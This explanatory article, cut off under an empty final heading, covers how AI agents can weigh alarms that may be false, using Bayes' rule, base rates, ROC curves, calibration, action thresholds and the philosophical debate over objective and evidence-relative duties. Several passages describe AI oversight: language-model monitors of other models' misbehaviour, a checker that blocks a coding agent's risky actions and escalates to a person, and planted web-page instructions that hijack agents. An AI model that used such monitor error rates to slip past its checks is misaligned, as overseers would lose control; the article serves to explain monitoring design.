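# How AI agents should act on alarms and sensor readings that may be false

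## What an alarm tells an agent

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running commands, steering a robot or closing a valve. It can rarely observe the facts that matter most to its choice. To judge whether a chemical plant has a leak or a computer network has an intruder, it has to rely on an alarm, a gauge, a log entry or another program's warning, any of which may be wrong. Radar operators, physicians and power-station crews faced this problem long before AI agents, and most of the mathematics for handling it comes from their fields.

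The *state* is the fact the agent cares about but cannot see directly, such as whether there is a leak. The *signal* is what the agent observes, and a *monitor* is any device or program that produces signals about a state. The *action* is what the agent does in response, which may be nothing. If the state is either yes or no, and the alarm either sounds or stays silent, there are four possible outcomes. When there is a problem, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When there is no problem, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct silence.

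### A plant with a leak alarm

This example uses invented round numbers for an agent that runs a plant. Each shift has a 1% chance of a leak. This is the *base rate*, how often the problem occurs regardless of any signal. The alarm has a *hit rate* of 95%, so it sounds in 95 of every 100 shifts with a leak, and a *false-alarm rate* of 5%, so it sounds in 5 of every 100 shifts without one. Shutting the plant down costs 10 and prevents all damage from a leak. Running the plant with a leak costs 100, and running it without one costs nothing. The agent can also order an inspection for 1.

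The *expected cost* of an action is the average of what it would cost in each possible state, weighted by how probable each state is. Before any signal, leaving the plant running has an expected cost of 0.01 × 100 = 1 per shift, while a shutdown costs 10 whatever the state. A signal leaves the costs alone and changes the probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In words, the probability of a leak given an alarm is the probability of a leak and an alarm together, divided by the probability of an alarm from any cause:

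P(leak | alarm) = P(leak) × P(alarm | leak) / (P(leak) × P(alarm | leak) + P(no leak) × P(alarm | no leak))

The vertical bar means "given". With the plant's numbers, the probability of a leak after an alarm is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495) = 0.161, or about 16%. This is the *posterior probability*, the probability after the agent takes the signal into account. If the alarm stays silent, the same rule gives a leak probability of 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.9405), or about 0.05%.

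Counting shifts makes the result easier to see. Over 10,000 shifts the plant would have, on average:

| | Leak | No leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 hits | 495 false alarms | 590 |
| Silence | 5 misses | 9,405 correct silences | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 alarms, 95 are real.

Working in odds gives the same answer more quickly. The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is how many times more probable the signal is if the problem is real than if it is not. For the alarm it is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the signal are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds of a leak start at 1 to 99, so the alarm raises them to 19 to 99, which is a probability of 19 / (19 + 99) = 0.161. The alarm is strong evidence by most standards, since it makes a leak sixteen times as probable, but a leak was very improbable to begin with. Whether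 16% justifies a shutdown depends on the costs, which determine an *action threshold*, the posterior probability above which acting on the alarm has the lower expected cost.

### Why most of the alarms are false

The hit rate is the probability of an alarm given a leak, but the agent needs the probability of a leak given an alarm, which also depends on the base rate. Because few shifts have a leak, false alarms (5% of 9,900 shifts, or 495) far outnumber true ones (95% of 100 shifts, or 95). Many people overlook the base rate and expect a 95% hit rate to mean that an alarm is 95% likely to be right, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*.

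Even if the alarm caught every leak, the probability that an alarm means a real leak would rise only from 16.1% to 16.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to about 66%. As a rule of thumb, an alarm with a high hit rate is more likely true than false only if its false-alarm rate is below the base rate.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) calculates what share of alarms would be real in software that watches computer logs for break-ins. It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Signs of a break-in are rarer than the disease in Axelsson's computer example, which assumes a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions that each touch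 ten records. Only 2 in 100,000 records therefore involve an intrusion. Even a detector that missed nothing would have to raise false alarms on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it raised them on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

Detectors have not come close to that target. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, a 2022 review of work since Axelsson, puts the false-alarm rate of most machine-learning detectors around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000. At Axelsson's hypothetical site, a rate of 1 in 100 would mean that roughly one alarm in 500 was real. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) discusses the same fallacy for software that looks for structural damage in images.

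Such alarms still have value. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal wastes resources because so many are false, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how common problems are where the monitor runs. If the same plant alarm were tested on shifts half of which had leaks, 95% of its alarms would be real. Published tests of monitors often contain far more problems than ordinary use does. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors of other models' work on 3,010 cases, exactly half of which were misbehaviour. The monitors' miss rates and false-alarm rates may carry over to real use if the cases are similar enough, but the share of their alarms that were correct would not.

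### Two ways for a monitor to be poor

An alarm usually sounds when a score, such as a gas concentration or a model's rating of how suspicious an action looks, passes an adjustable threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but produces more false alarms. The *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from wartime radar) plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. A useless monitor gives a diagonal line, since its alarm is equally likely with or without a problem. A perfect monitor's curve reaches the corner where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero.

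The *area under the curve* summarizes this in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen problem case scores higher than a randomly chosen problem-free case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose a gas reading triggers the plant's alarm, and readings with and without a leak follow bell curves of equal width. If the alarm has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the area under its ROC curve is about 0.99, which looks excellent, but five out of six of its alarms are still false. Raising the threshold until the hit rate drops to 80% would cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.7% and raise the probability that an alarm means a leak to 53%, but the alarm would miss 20 leaks in 100 instead of 5. Lowering the threshold to catch 99% of leaks would raise the false-alarm rate to about 17% and reduce that probability to 6%. The area is the same in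 all three cases because it depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate of leaks.

Language-model monitors show the same trade-off. Across the 22 models that Yang and colleagues tested, those with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54), though some models were worse than others on both counts. When the monitors had to quote evidence for their verdicts, they missed fewer safety and permission violations but raised false alarms much more often. A small model given extra training on examples of sycophancy, where an AI system bends its answer to fit a cue or please a user, missed very little in almost every category, but its false-alarm rates were between 64% and 93%. An alarm that sounds in 93% of harmless cases has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.93, or about 1.08, so it provides almost no evidence of a problem, even if it misses none.

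Some monitors output a probability, which can be wrong even when the monitor correctly ranks problems above non-problems. A monitor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, a leak occurs in one in five of the shifts for which a calibrated leak monitor outputs 20%.

Either quality can exist without the other. Imagine a monitor that outputs 1% in every shift. Over 10,000 shifts there are 100 leaks, as its figure implies, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it is useless because its output is the same whether or not there is a leak, and its area under the curve is 0.5. A second monitor outputs 60% in every shift with a leak and 40% in every shift without one. It separates the two perfectly, so its area is 1, but it is badly calibrated because the correct figures would be 100% and 0%. An agent that trusted the 40% would calculate an expected cost of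 40 for running a plant with no leak.

Someone with good records could correct the second monitor by relabelling its outputs, reading 60% as 100% and 40% as zero. Relabelling can't fix the first monitor, because its output doesn't vary. A bare alarm comes without a probability, but an agent can still make the second monitor's kind of error by assigning a miscalibrated one, as it would if it treated the plant's alarm as a 95% chance of a leak.

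### Signals that agents act on today

Physical sensors are the closest match to the plant example. In June 2026 Honeywell (2026) introduced a control-room platform in which AI agents handle process abnormalities, with a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. The company reports that in pilots the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents. This lead time does not show how many of the predictions were right.

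Sometimes the agent must also read the instrument itself, which adds a second source of error. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that lets robots read pressure gauges and sight glasses during plant inspections. The model succeeded on 93% of readings when it could zoom in and run code to measure the dial, compared with 23% for the previous version. At the 93% rate, about one reading in fourteen would still fail even if the gauge were working correctly.

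CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies in several countries, warns that alarm errors from AI can cause needless downtime or safety incidents. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. The plant agent would go against that advice if it ran on a language model and could shut the plant down by itself. The guidance also asks operators to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones, as quoted in Inside Telecom's *CISA, Five Eyes Partners Guidance on AI Integration in OT Systems*.

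Software alerts, such as Axelsson's intrusion alarms, reach an agent as text. So do tool results, which are what the agent gets back when it runs a command, opens a file or fetches a web page. A failed test may be caused by a real bug or a broken test, and a web page may contain instructions that an attacker planted.

Warnings can also come from other models. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two kinds that the company's coding agent receives. One program scans tool results and adds a warning to the agent's context when the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. A separate model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. When it blocks one, the agent gets a tool result containing the refusal and an instruction to find a safer path.

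This checker works in two stages. The first, quick and cautious, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second, slower stage rechecked whatever the first had flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. By August 2026 the checker was becoming the default on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one planted dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

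Those last two figures are hit rates, so, as in the plant, the chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how rare the danger is. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in a thousand is dangerous. With a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, about 17% of blocks would be correct, almost the same posterior as for the leak. But a false block does little harm. According to Anthropic, it leads to a single retry, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to a person.

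## Whether the agent should follow its evidence or the facts

Suppose the plant's alarm sounds, the agent orders an inspection, and the inspection finds no leak. The agent could have kept the plant running and saved the cost of checking. One observer might say the agent chose wrongly because there was no leak, while another might say it chose well because a 16% chance of a leak was worth checking. Moral philosophers have argued for more than a century over which kind of judgement determines what someone ought to do. Designers of AI agents face a similar question when they decide what a decision rule should aim at, as does anyone who reviews an agent's choices for mistakes.

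*Objectivism* is the view that what an agent ought to do depends on all the facts, known or not. *Perspectivism* is the view that it depends on the evidence available to the agent.

### A doctor, ten miners and three drugs

Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, imagines a doctor whose patient will soon die without treatment. Her evidence indicates that treatment A is the cure and treatment B is lethal, but the reverse is true. Objectivists hold that she ought to give B, which would save the patient. Perspectivists hold that she ought to give A, because anyone with her evidence would expect B to kill. Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, adds that the doctor has researched the question carefully and has no time to do more. Fox finds both answers appealing and expects that intuition alone would not settle the dispute.

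An objectivist can say that this doctor aims at the best act and misses, but that description doesn't fit the rescuer in a case that goes back to the philosopher Donald Regan. In the version in Parfit's *What We Together Do* (1988), rising water has trapped ten miners, who are equally likely to be together in shaft A or shaft B. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. Closing either of the first two saves five on average, so the rescuer ought to close the third, despite knowing that one of the other gates would save all ten.

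Frank Jackson's case, published in 1991, has the same structure. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a skin complaint that is a nuisance but no danger to him. Drug B will partly cure it. One of drugs A and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman put numbers on the outcomes, which Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, reproduces:

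| | If A is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Almost everyone agrees that Jill should give drug B. Yet drug B is not the best option in either column, and she knows it.

### The same structure in the plant

After an alarm, the plant agent can keep the plant running, shut it down, or pay 1 to inspect it and then shut down only if there is a leak. Assume an inspection is always correct and finishes in time to prevent any damage.

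| Act after an alarm | Cost if there is a leak (16.1%) | Cost if there is no leak (83.9%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 100 | 0 | 16.1 |
| Shut down | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Inspect first | 11 | 1 | 2.6 |

Inspecting has by far the lowest expected cost, but it is never the best act given the facts. It would be better to shut down at once if there is a leak and to keep the plant running if there isn't, because either would save the cost of the inspection. The agent can work this out before it chooses, and it pays for the inspection only because it does not know whether there is a leak. In decision theory, the *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before acting, not counting the cost of learning it, so it is the most an agent should pay to find out. If the inspection were free, the agent's expected cost after an alarm would be about 1.6, compared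 with 10 for shutting down at once, so the value of information is about 8.4. The inspection costs 1, which leaves a net gain of about 7.4.

Two plausible rules lead an agent to choose the wrong act in this case. An agent that rules out every act it knows is not the best would reject the inspection and choose the shutdown over keeping the plant running, at an expected cost of 10. An agent that chooses the act most likely to be the best would keep the plant running, because that is the best act after 84% of alarms, but this has the highest expected cost of the three acts.

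### What the two sides hold

The classic statement of objectivism is in G. E. Moore's *Ethics* (1912), which holds that the right act is the one that would in fact have the best results. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, notes that Fred Feldman accepts the implication for cases like Jackson's and insists that the doctor ought to give whichever drug would actually be best.

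Most objectivists soften this by separating wrongdoing from blame. Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* describes a woman named Chen who can flip a light switch to help someone find a lost wallet. She doesn't know that the switch will also set off a bomb that kills twenty people. For an objectivist, flipping it is wrong, but Chen is blameless, like someone who mistakenly takes another person's identical jacket from a cloakroom. Given what she believes, she would even deserve blame for refusing to help. Kiesewetter replies that this leaves the practical problem unsolved. If Jill would deserve blame for giving anything except drug B, then a theory of what she ought to do should be able to lead her to drug B, but objectivism leads her away from it.

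Jackson, Zimmerman, Kiesewetter and Mason are all perspectivists, though they define the evidence differently. Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* defends the Prospective View, on which an agent ought to choose the option most reasonable for it from the moral point of view. In the simplest form of the view, this is the option with the highest expected value given the agent's evidence. Mason and others call this kind of view *prospectivism*.

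Mason's own argument for it starts from the wide agreement that Jill should avoid drugs A and C because each might kill her patient. Mason concludes that the standard of right action must already take risk into account. Mason restricts the argument to moral theories in which it matters how good the outcomes are. Someone with an absolute duty to honour their parents might not know which of two acts would honour them and which would insult them terribly. That person still could not choose a third act that would insult their parents slightly, because a theory made only of absolute duties has no measure of goodness that would make a second-best act worth choosing.

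### Whether facts can guide a choice

Jackson argues that a theory of right action has to guide action, and that an agent cannot be guided by the fact that an act would have the best results if the agent is unaware of that fact. Jackson says ethics needs "a story from the inside of an agent" (quoted in Mason).

Kiesewetter goes further and argues that objectivism would misguide people, because rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do. If Jill were a rational objectivist, she would believe that she ought not to give drug B, since she must avoid it to give the best drug. She would then intend to avoid it, and would be left with a 50% risk of killing John in order to clear up his skin. In the plant, an agent that reasoned the same way would reject the inspection.

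Graham responds that people who demand guidance from a theory rarely explain how it should be usable, or by whom. Mason, although a perspectivist, has similar doubts. If a theory counts as guiding when a reasonably wise person could apply it, many actual people still could not follow perspectivism, because they would misjudge the probabilities. If it has to guide each person as they are, perspectivism fails, as does objectivism. Feldman has argued separately that utilitarians who worry that their theory is impractical should not turn to expected utility, since that version does not solve the problem either.

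Fox tries to avoid these objections with a weaker premise, which requires only that a moral theory can sometimes guide someone correctly. This means that the person reasons properly from the theory to the act, and acts for the reasons the theory recognises. Fox argues that objectivism makes even this impossible. The argument assumes that an objectivist about action must also be an objectivist about belief, and so must hold that what people ought to believe depends on the facts and not on their evidence. An objectivist could reject that assumption, but would then have to accept that the doctor with misleading evidence ought to believe that she should prescribe the lethal pill, and also ought not to intend to prescribe it. She would be irrational if she did everything she ought.

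### Degrees of wrongness, and a case against perspectivism

Kiesewetter assumes that an objectivist will avoid every act known to be wrong. Graham denies this in *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness*, arguing that a conscientious person's concern to avoid wrongdoing depends on how wrong each option would be. Jill can therefore give drug B, which she knows is a small wrong, to avoid the risk of killing John, which would be a grave one.

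The plant example shows how close this brings the two sides. The seriousness of a wrong can be measured by how much more an act costs than the best act in the same state. After an alarm, keeping the plant running costs 90 extra if there is a leak and nothing extra otherwise, for an average of about 14.5. Shutting down costs nothing extra if there is a leak and 10 extra otherwise, for an average of about 8.4. Inspecting always costs 1 extra. This measure always ranks the acts in the same order as expected cost does, because it subtracts the same amount from every act's expected cost. Graham could measure seriousness differently, but an objectivist who used this measure and minimised the average would choose exactly as a perspectivist does.

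Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, objects that the advice to avoid grave risks does not come from objectivism, which ranks acts by the actual facts and not by their risks. Graham answers that "Jill ought to give drug B" uses a practical "ought" about means and ends, which even a devil might use in choosing a plague over an earthquake. Smith finds this unconvincing, because people would still think that Jill morally ought to give drug B even if she did not care about acting morally. Graham later tied the "ought" to the goals that Jill ideally should have. Smith replies that this ideal is a moral one, so the "ought" is moral too.

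Smith is just as critical of the argument for perspectivism. In his version of that argument, Zimmerman claims that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. Since a conscientious Jill gives drug B, he concludes that giving it cannot be wrong and that objectivism must be false. Smith constructs a case in which the same reasoning would refute perspectivism.

Harry, another physician, has a patient with a tremor and three options. If he gives no treatment, the worst outcome is that the tremor continues and she loses the use of a foot. Treatment F might cause her to lose the use of her left hand, and treatment G the use of her right hand, which would be worse. Smith values these worst outcomes at −30, −110 and −160. Harry does not know how probable any of them is. A reliable senior colleague tells him only that giving no treatment does not have the highest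 expected value. This could well be true, for instance if the foot was very likely to fail without treatment and F almost never harmed the hand. But Harry does not know whether those are the probabilities, or whether F is better than G, and Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still give no treatment. If so, Harry does what he knows to be wrong by the perspectivist standard, just as Jill does what she knows to be wrong by the objectivist one.

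Harry's choice follows the *minimax* rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Smith concludes that this form of argument cannot establish any standard of obligation, not even minimax, since one could invent a further case in which the agent lacked the information to apply that rule too.

Mason's reply depends on the version of perspectivism. If the standard uses Harry's own beliefs, the colleague's remark changes little, because Harry still cannot compare F with G, and doing nothing may remain the right choice for him. If it uses the beliefs a reasonable doctor would have, Smith's counterexample works, but perspectivists can accept it, as Feldman accepts Jackson's. Zimmerman had already conceded in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?* (2006) that there may be no very helpful answer for people who do not know what they ought to do. He later revised his view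 significantly in *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, in response to Smith.

An AI agent with an alarm of unknown accuracy is in much the same position as Harry. If its rule is to maximise expected value, it can't choose an action until someone supplies the probabilities or a fallback.

### Advice from someone who knows more

The way people give advice seems to support objectivism. Suppose an expert who knows that drug A is the cure tells Jill, "You ought to give A." The expert seems to be right, even though Jill's evidence at that moment favours drug B. Judith Jarvis Thomson and Graham both argue from cases like this. In one of Graham's, which Mason discusses, someone has promised to turn on a light at six o'clock. It is six, but all of that person's evidence indicates that it is not. A friend who knows the time says that the person is obliged to turn on the light. Graham thinks the friend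 is right, and concludes that the obligation cannot depend on the promiser's evidence.

Mason thinks Graham assumes what he needs to prove. The friend's remark is natural, but it could be short for "the evidence from my point of view points to turning on the light". Jill would treat the expert's remark the same way, asking what the expert had found out rather than dismissing the remark as false or simply obeying it.

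Kiesewetter rejects explanations that give the expert's "ought" a different meaning from Jill's. If the meanings differed, the expert would not be disagreeing with Jill, and it would make no sense for Jill to say afterwards that she had been wrong. Kiesewetter argues that what someone ought to do depends on the evidence they have when they act. By the time Jill has to choose, the expert will have told her which drug is the cure. The advice is therefore true when the expert gives it, partly because it gives Jill that evidence.

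On this account, what Jill ought to do depends on why the advice fails to reach or convince her. If she can't hear the expert, or has good reason to distrust the expert, she ought to give drug B. If she hears the advice but distrusts the expert for no good reason, she ought to give drug A, because that is what she would conclude if she used her evidence properly. The hardest case for Kiesewetter is a bystander who knows the answer, keeps it secret and says, "You ought to give B." He accepts that this is literally true but calls it misleading, because people who say such things imply that they are using the best information they could share.

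*What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), a blog post about Graham's book, raises a further problem for the argument from advice. Advisers often have better evidence than the person they advise but still don't know all the facts, so they recommend whatever has the highest expected value on their evidence. With the values in the table, an expert who was 90% sure that drug A was the cure should still recommend drug B, because A would have an expected value of only 35. That would be good advice, even though drug B is certainly not the best drug. So people's advice does not consistently follow the facts.

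For an AI agent, a warning from another program is advice of this sort. If Kiesewetter is right, whether the agent ought to act on the warning depends on whether its evidence justifies trusting the source. When the source is a monitor, that evidence includes the monitor's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

### Two senses of "ought"

Perhaps both sides are right but use "ought" in different senses. Parfit calls an act objectively right if the agent ought to do it given all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if the agent ought to do it given what the agent has reason to believe. He treats the objective sense as a moral theory's ideal but thinks it has little practical importance, because people deciding what to do should aim at subjective rightness. Smith also accepts two senses. According to the blog post, the objective "ought" picks out the act that an ideal observer would hope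 for, and the subjective one picks out the most sensible act.

Kiesewetter, Fox and Graham all object that someone deciding what to do needs a single answer. Jill can believe that she objectively ought to avoid drug B and subjectively ought to give it, but she cannot intend to do both. If she asks which "ought" to follow, the answer must itself use one of the two senses, which raises the same dispute again.

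An agent sometimes should not do what it knows it objectively ought to do. Muñoz and Spencer show this in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* with a version of the miners case. There are a hundred miners, and the rescuer can block either of two shafts or leave both open. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one drowns everyone, and blocking neither drowns ten. The rescuer knows that the best act is to block one particular shaft, and therefore knows that it is objectively right to block a shaft. But blocking one would be reckless, because the rescuer doesn't know which shaft is the right one. The plant agent likewise knows that the best act is one that skips the inspection. An adviser could truthfully tell it that it objectively ought to skip the inspection, but telling it only that would be terrible advice.

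Researchers have also built the two senses into formal logics. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) presents one as part of work that aims to test the ethical behaviour of AI systems with automated theorem proving. It starts from puzzles by the philosopher John Horty. In the first, an agent can bet on whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails. It gets €10 for a correct bet, nothing for a wrong one and €5 for not betting. In a logic with only an objective "ought", the agent knows that it ought to bet, because one of the two bets is always the best act.

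The new logic adds a subjective "ought". It rules out an act only if some other act does at least as well in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from its own, and better in at least one. The agent then has no subjective duty to bet or to refrain, since each of the three acts could turn out better than the others. If refraining also paid €10, the agent would have a subjective duty to refrain, because betting could gain it nothing. This method doesn't use probabilities, so it could not require the plant agent to inspect, because each of that agent's three options beats each of the others in one of the two states.

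### Whose evidence counts

If right action depends on the agent's perspective, the narrowest view is that this perspective includes only what the agent actually believes. Kiesewetter objects that people could then escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth for which they had overwhelming evidence. According to Mason, Zimmerman also objects that agents would always know what they ought to do through introspection alone, and that severely misguided people, even Hitler, would be acting rightly.

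The base-rate fallacy gives a less extreme example. Suppose the plant agent has the correct error rates but treats every alarm as a 95% chance of a leak. It calculates an average cost of 95 for keeping the plant running, 10.5 for inspecting and 10 for shutting down, so it shuts down. On the belief-based view, this is what it ought to do. But its evidence supports a probability of 16%, at which shutting down costs nearly four times as much on average as inspecting.

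Kiesewetter holds that an agent should follow the evidence available to it, which is roughly the facts it would take into account if it used its rational capacities properly. Mason points out that a full account must set separate standards for the agent's beliefs about its situation, its probabilities and its values. Each standard could be what the agent actually has, what a reasonable agent would have, or what a perfectly rational agent would have. Mason chooses the reasonable agent for all three, because requiring perfect rationality is too demanding and a perfectly rational agent would never get into some of the situations that real agents face. Jackson combines the agent's actual beliefs with the correct account of value.

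It is harder to say whether what an agent ought to do depends on information it lacks but could easily get. Thomson, after decades as an objectivist, came to hold roughly that only facts that some human being could know are relevant. Kiesewetter replies that this still misguides Jill, because if she knew that an unreachable stranger could identify the cure, she would again have to conclude that she ought not to give drug B. On Kiesewetter's view, evidence counts if it is available to the agent at the time of action. If Jill does not have to choose until tomorrow, she can reasonably think that today's evidence favours drug B and still look for more. Likewise, the plant agent ought to inspect first and then do whatever the result supports. Failing to look for evidence it could easily get would be a mistake, even if the agent's later choices fitted the evidence it had.

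### From the best average result to a decision rule

The dispute is about a *standard*, the test by which an act counts as right or wrong. A *decision procedure* is the rule an agent follows in choosing. The two can differ, because a standard may be too slow or difficult to apply in the moment. Smith's theory places an objective standard above a ranked set of decision guides, from maximising expected value to doing what one's predecessor in office did in similar circumstances. Mason also accepts that calculating expected value can be self-defeating when it takes too long, and that a rule of thumb may then do better. An agent in charge of a plant might follow the instruction "inspect when the alarm sounds, otherwise keep running" and never calculate a probability.

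If designers care only about actual results, they can still work out which procedure to build. A procedure can respond only to signals, taken here to include everything that the agent observes and remembers. It cannot respond to the state itself. Whenever two cases produce the same signals, the agent has to treat them alike, even if there is a leak in one and not in the other. Over many cases, the average cost of a rule is therefore

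average cost = Σ P(signal) × [ Σ P(state | signal) × cost(act chosen for that signal, state) ]

where the outer sum runs over all possible signals and the inner one over all possible states. The part in square brackets is the expected cost of an act given a signal. What the rule does after one signal has no effect on the brackets for the others, so a designer can minimise each one separately, and the total is lowest when every bracket is. The rule with the best average of actual results is thus the one that chooses the act with the best expected value after each signal. Choosing at random among acts cannot improve on it, because the result would only be an average of the brackets for those acts.

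The plant's alarm has two possible signals, and the agent has three acts to choose from after each. Over 10,000 shifts, the total costs would be:

| | 590 shifts with an alarm | 9,410 silent shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 9,500 | 500 |
| Shut down | 5,900 | 94,100 |
| Inspect first | 1,540 | 9,460 |

A rule picks one entry from each column, which makes nine possible rules. The cheapest rule is to inspect after an alarm and otherwise keep running, which costs 2,040 in total. Shutting down after every alarm would cost 6,400, and ignoring the alarm would cost 10,000. If the agent could see leaks directly, its total cost would be only 1,000, for 100 shutdowns. The cheapest rule costs 1,040 more than that, of which 590 is for inspections and 450 comes from the five leaks that the alarm misses.

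An objectivist who wanted the best actual results would therefore build the same agent as a perspectivist. Parfit similarly says that groups of people who need to coordinate without communicating will on the whole produce the best effects if each person does what has the best predictable effects given the evidence. The objectivist would still consider each of the 590 inspections a small, blameless wrong, while the perspectivist would find nothing wrong with any of them.

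The derivation assumes that the agent faces many cases whose costs add up. If a single bad outcome could destroy the plant and end the series, or if the agent faced a choice only once, a good long-run average would be a weaker reason to follow the rule, and someone might reasonably accept a worse average to avoid a disaster. The derivation also assumes that leaks and false alarms stay as frequent as they were when someone measured them. If the sensor ages or leaks become more common, the old rule may no longer be the best. Finally, it assumes that the costs measure what actually matters, which they won't if the signals used to measure value are wrong.

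### Judging a choice by how it turned out

Because the rule is best only on average, it often looks bad in individual cases. There is no leak after 84% of alarms, and in those cases an agent that ignores the alarm does better by 1 than one that inspects. Someone who compared the two agents after a single alarm would therefore usually prefer the worse one. Even after ten alarms, there is a 17% chance that none was real, in which case the agent that ignored them all still has the better record. After twenty alarms, that chance is about 3%.

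Schroeder (2022), in *Rationality in Retrospect*, distinguishes the *correct* choice, which depends on the facts, from the *rational* one, which depends on the information the agent has. A poker player who calls a bet on good evidence and loses has made an incorrect but rational choice. Schroeder would praise the player for the choice and sympathize with them over the result, and would congratulate someone who won a foolish gamble but blame them for taking it.

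Schroeder argues that people should think about correctness when they are making a choice and about rationality when they look back on it, which is the reverse of the natural view. Judging past choices by their rationality suits the plant, because a reviewer who marked every unnecessary inspection as an error would push the agent towards ignoring alarms. The claim about making choices is harder to accept in cases like Jill's, where she already knows that the sensible choice is incorrect.

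Outcomes can still show that the agent's probabilities were wrong, but one outcome shows very little. If a reviewer suspected that half of all alarms were real, rather than 16%, a single false alarm would favour the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7. Ten false alarms in a row would favour it by about 177. The reviewer would then have good reason to reject the 50% estimate, but still no reason to think that any of the ten inspections had been a bad decision.

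## When an alarm is worth acting on

Inspecting is the plant agent's cheapest response to an alarm, but there may be nobody to send or no time to wait. The agent must then either shut the plant down or keep it running, knowing there is a 16% chance of a leak.

### The action threshold

Shutting down on a false alarm costs an extra 10, and missing a leak costs an extra 90. Let P be the posterior probability of a leak. Shutting down has the lower expected cost when

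P × 90 > (1 − P) × 10

which is the same as P > 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. In general,

action threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

where each cost is what the mistake adds to the cost of the better act. The agent should therefore shut down at 16%, even though the alarm is probably false. If a miss cost only 40, the threshold would be 10 / 50 = 20%, and the agent should keep the plant running after the same alarm.

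Physicians use this threshold to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Pauker and Kassirer developed it in the 1970s, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extends it to deciding whether to run a test first. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Using the plant's figures, B = 90 and H = 10, the threshold is again 10%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies the same rule to machine-learning classifiers, which should choose the answer with the lowest expected cost.

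An equivalent test looks at the strength of the signal. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and the odds of a leak before any signal are 1 to 99. A signal must therefore multiply the odds by at least 99 / 9 = 11 to justify a shutdown:

required likelihood ratio = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × odds against the problem

The alarm's likelihood ratio is 19, so it passes. If fewer than about one shift in 172 had a leak, the required ratio would be above 19 and the alarm would fail. If more than 68% of shifts had leaks, the probability of a leak would stay above 10% even when the alarm was silent, so the agent should always shut down. The alarm can change the agent's best choice only when the base rate is between these two figures.

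An agent that can see the gas reading can do better than one that sees only the alarm. The ratio of 19 is an average over all readings that set off the alarm, and some are much weaker evidence than others. With the bell curves assumed earlier, a reading that only just sets off the alarm is equally likely with or without a leak, so it is no reason to shut down. If the agent shut down only for readings with a ratio of at least 11, it would catch 82% of leaks with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. Over 10,000 shifts this would cost about 3,490, compared with 6,400 for shutting down after every alarm.

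### Capping false alarms when the base rate is unknown

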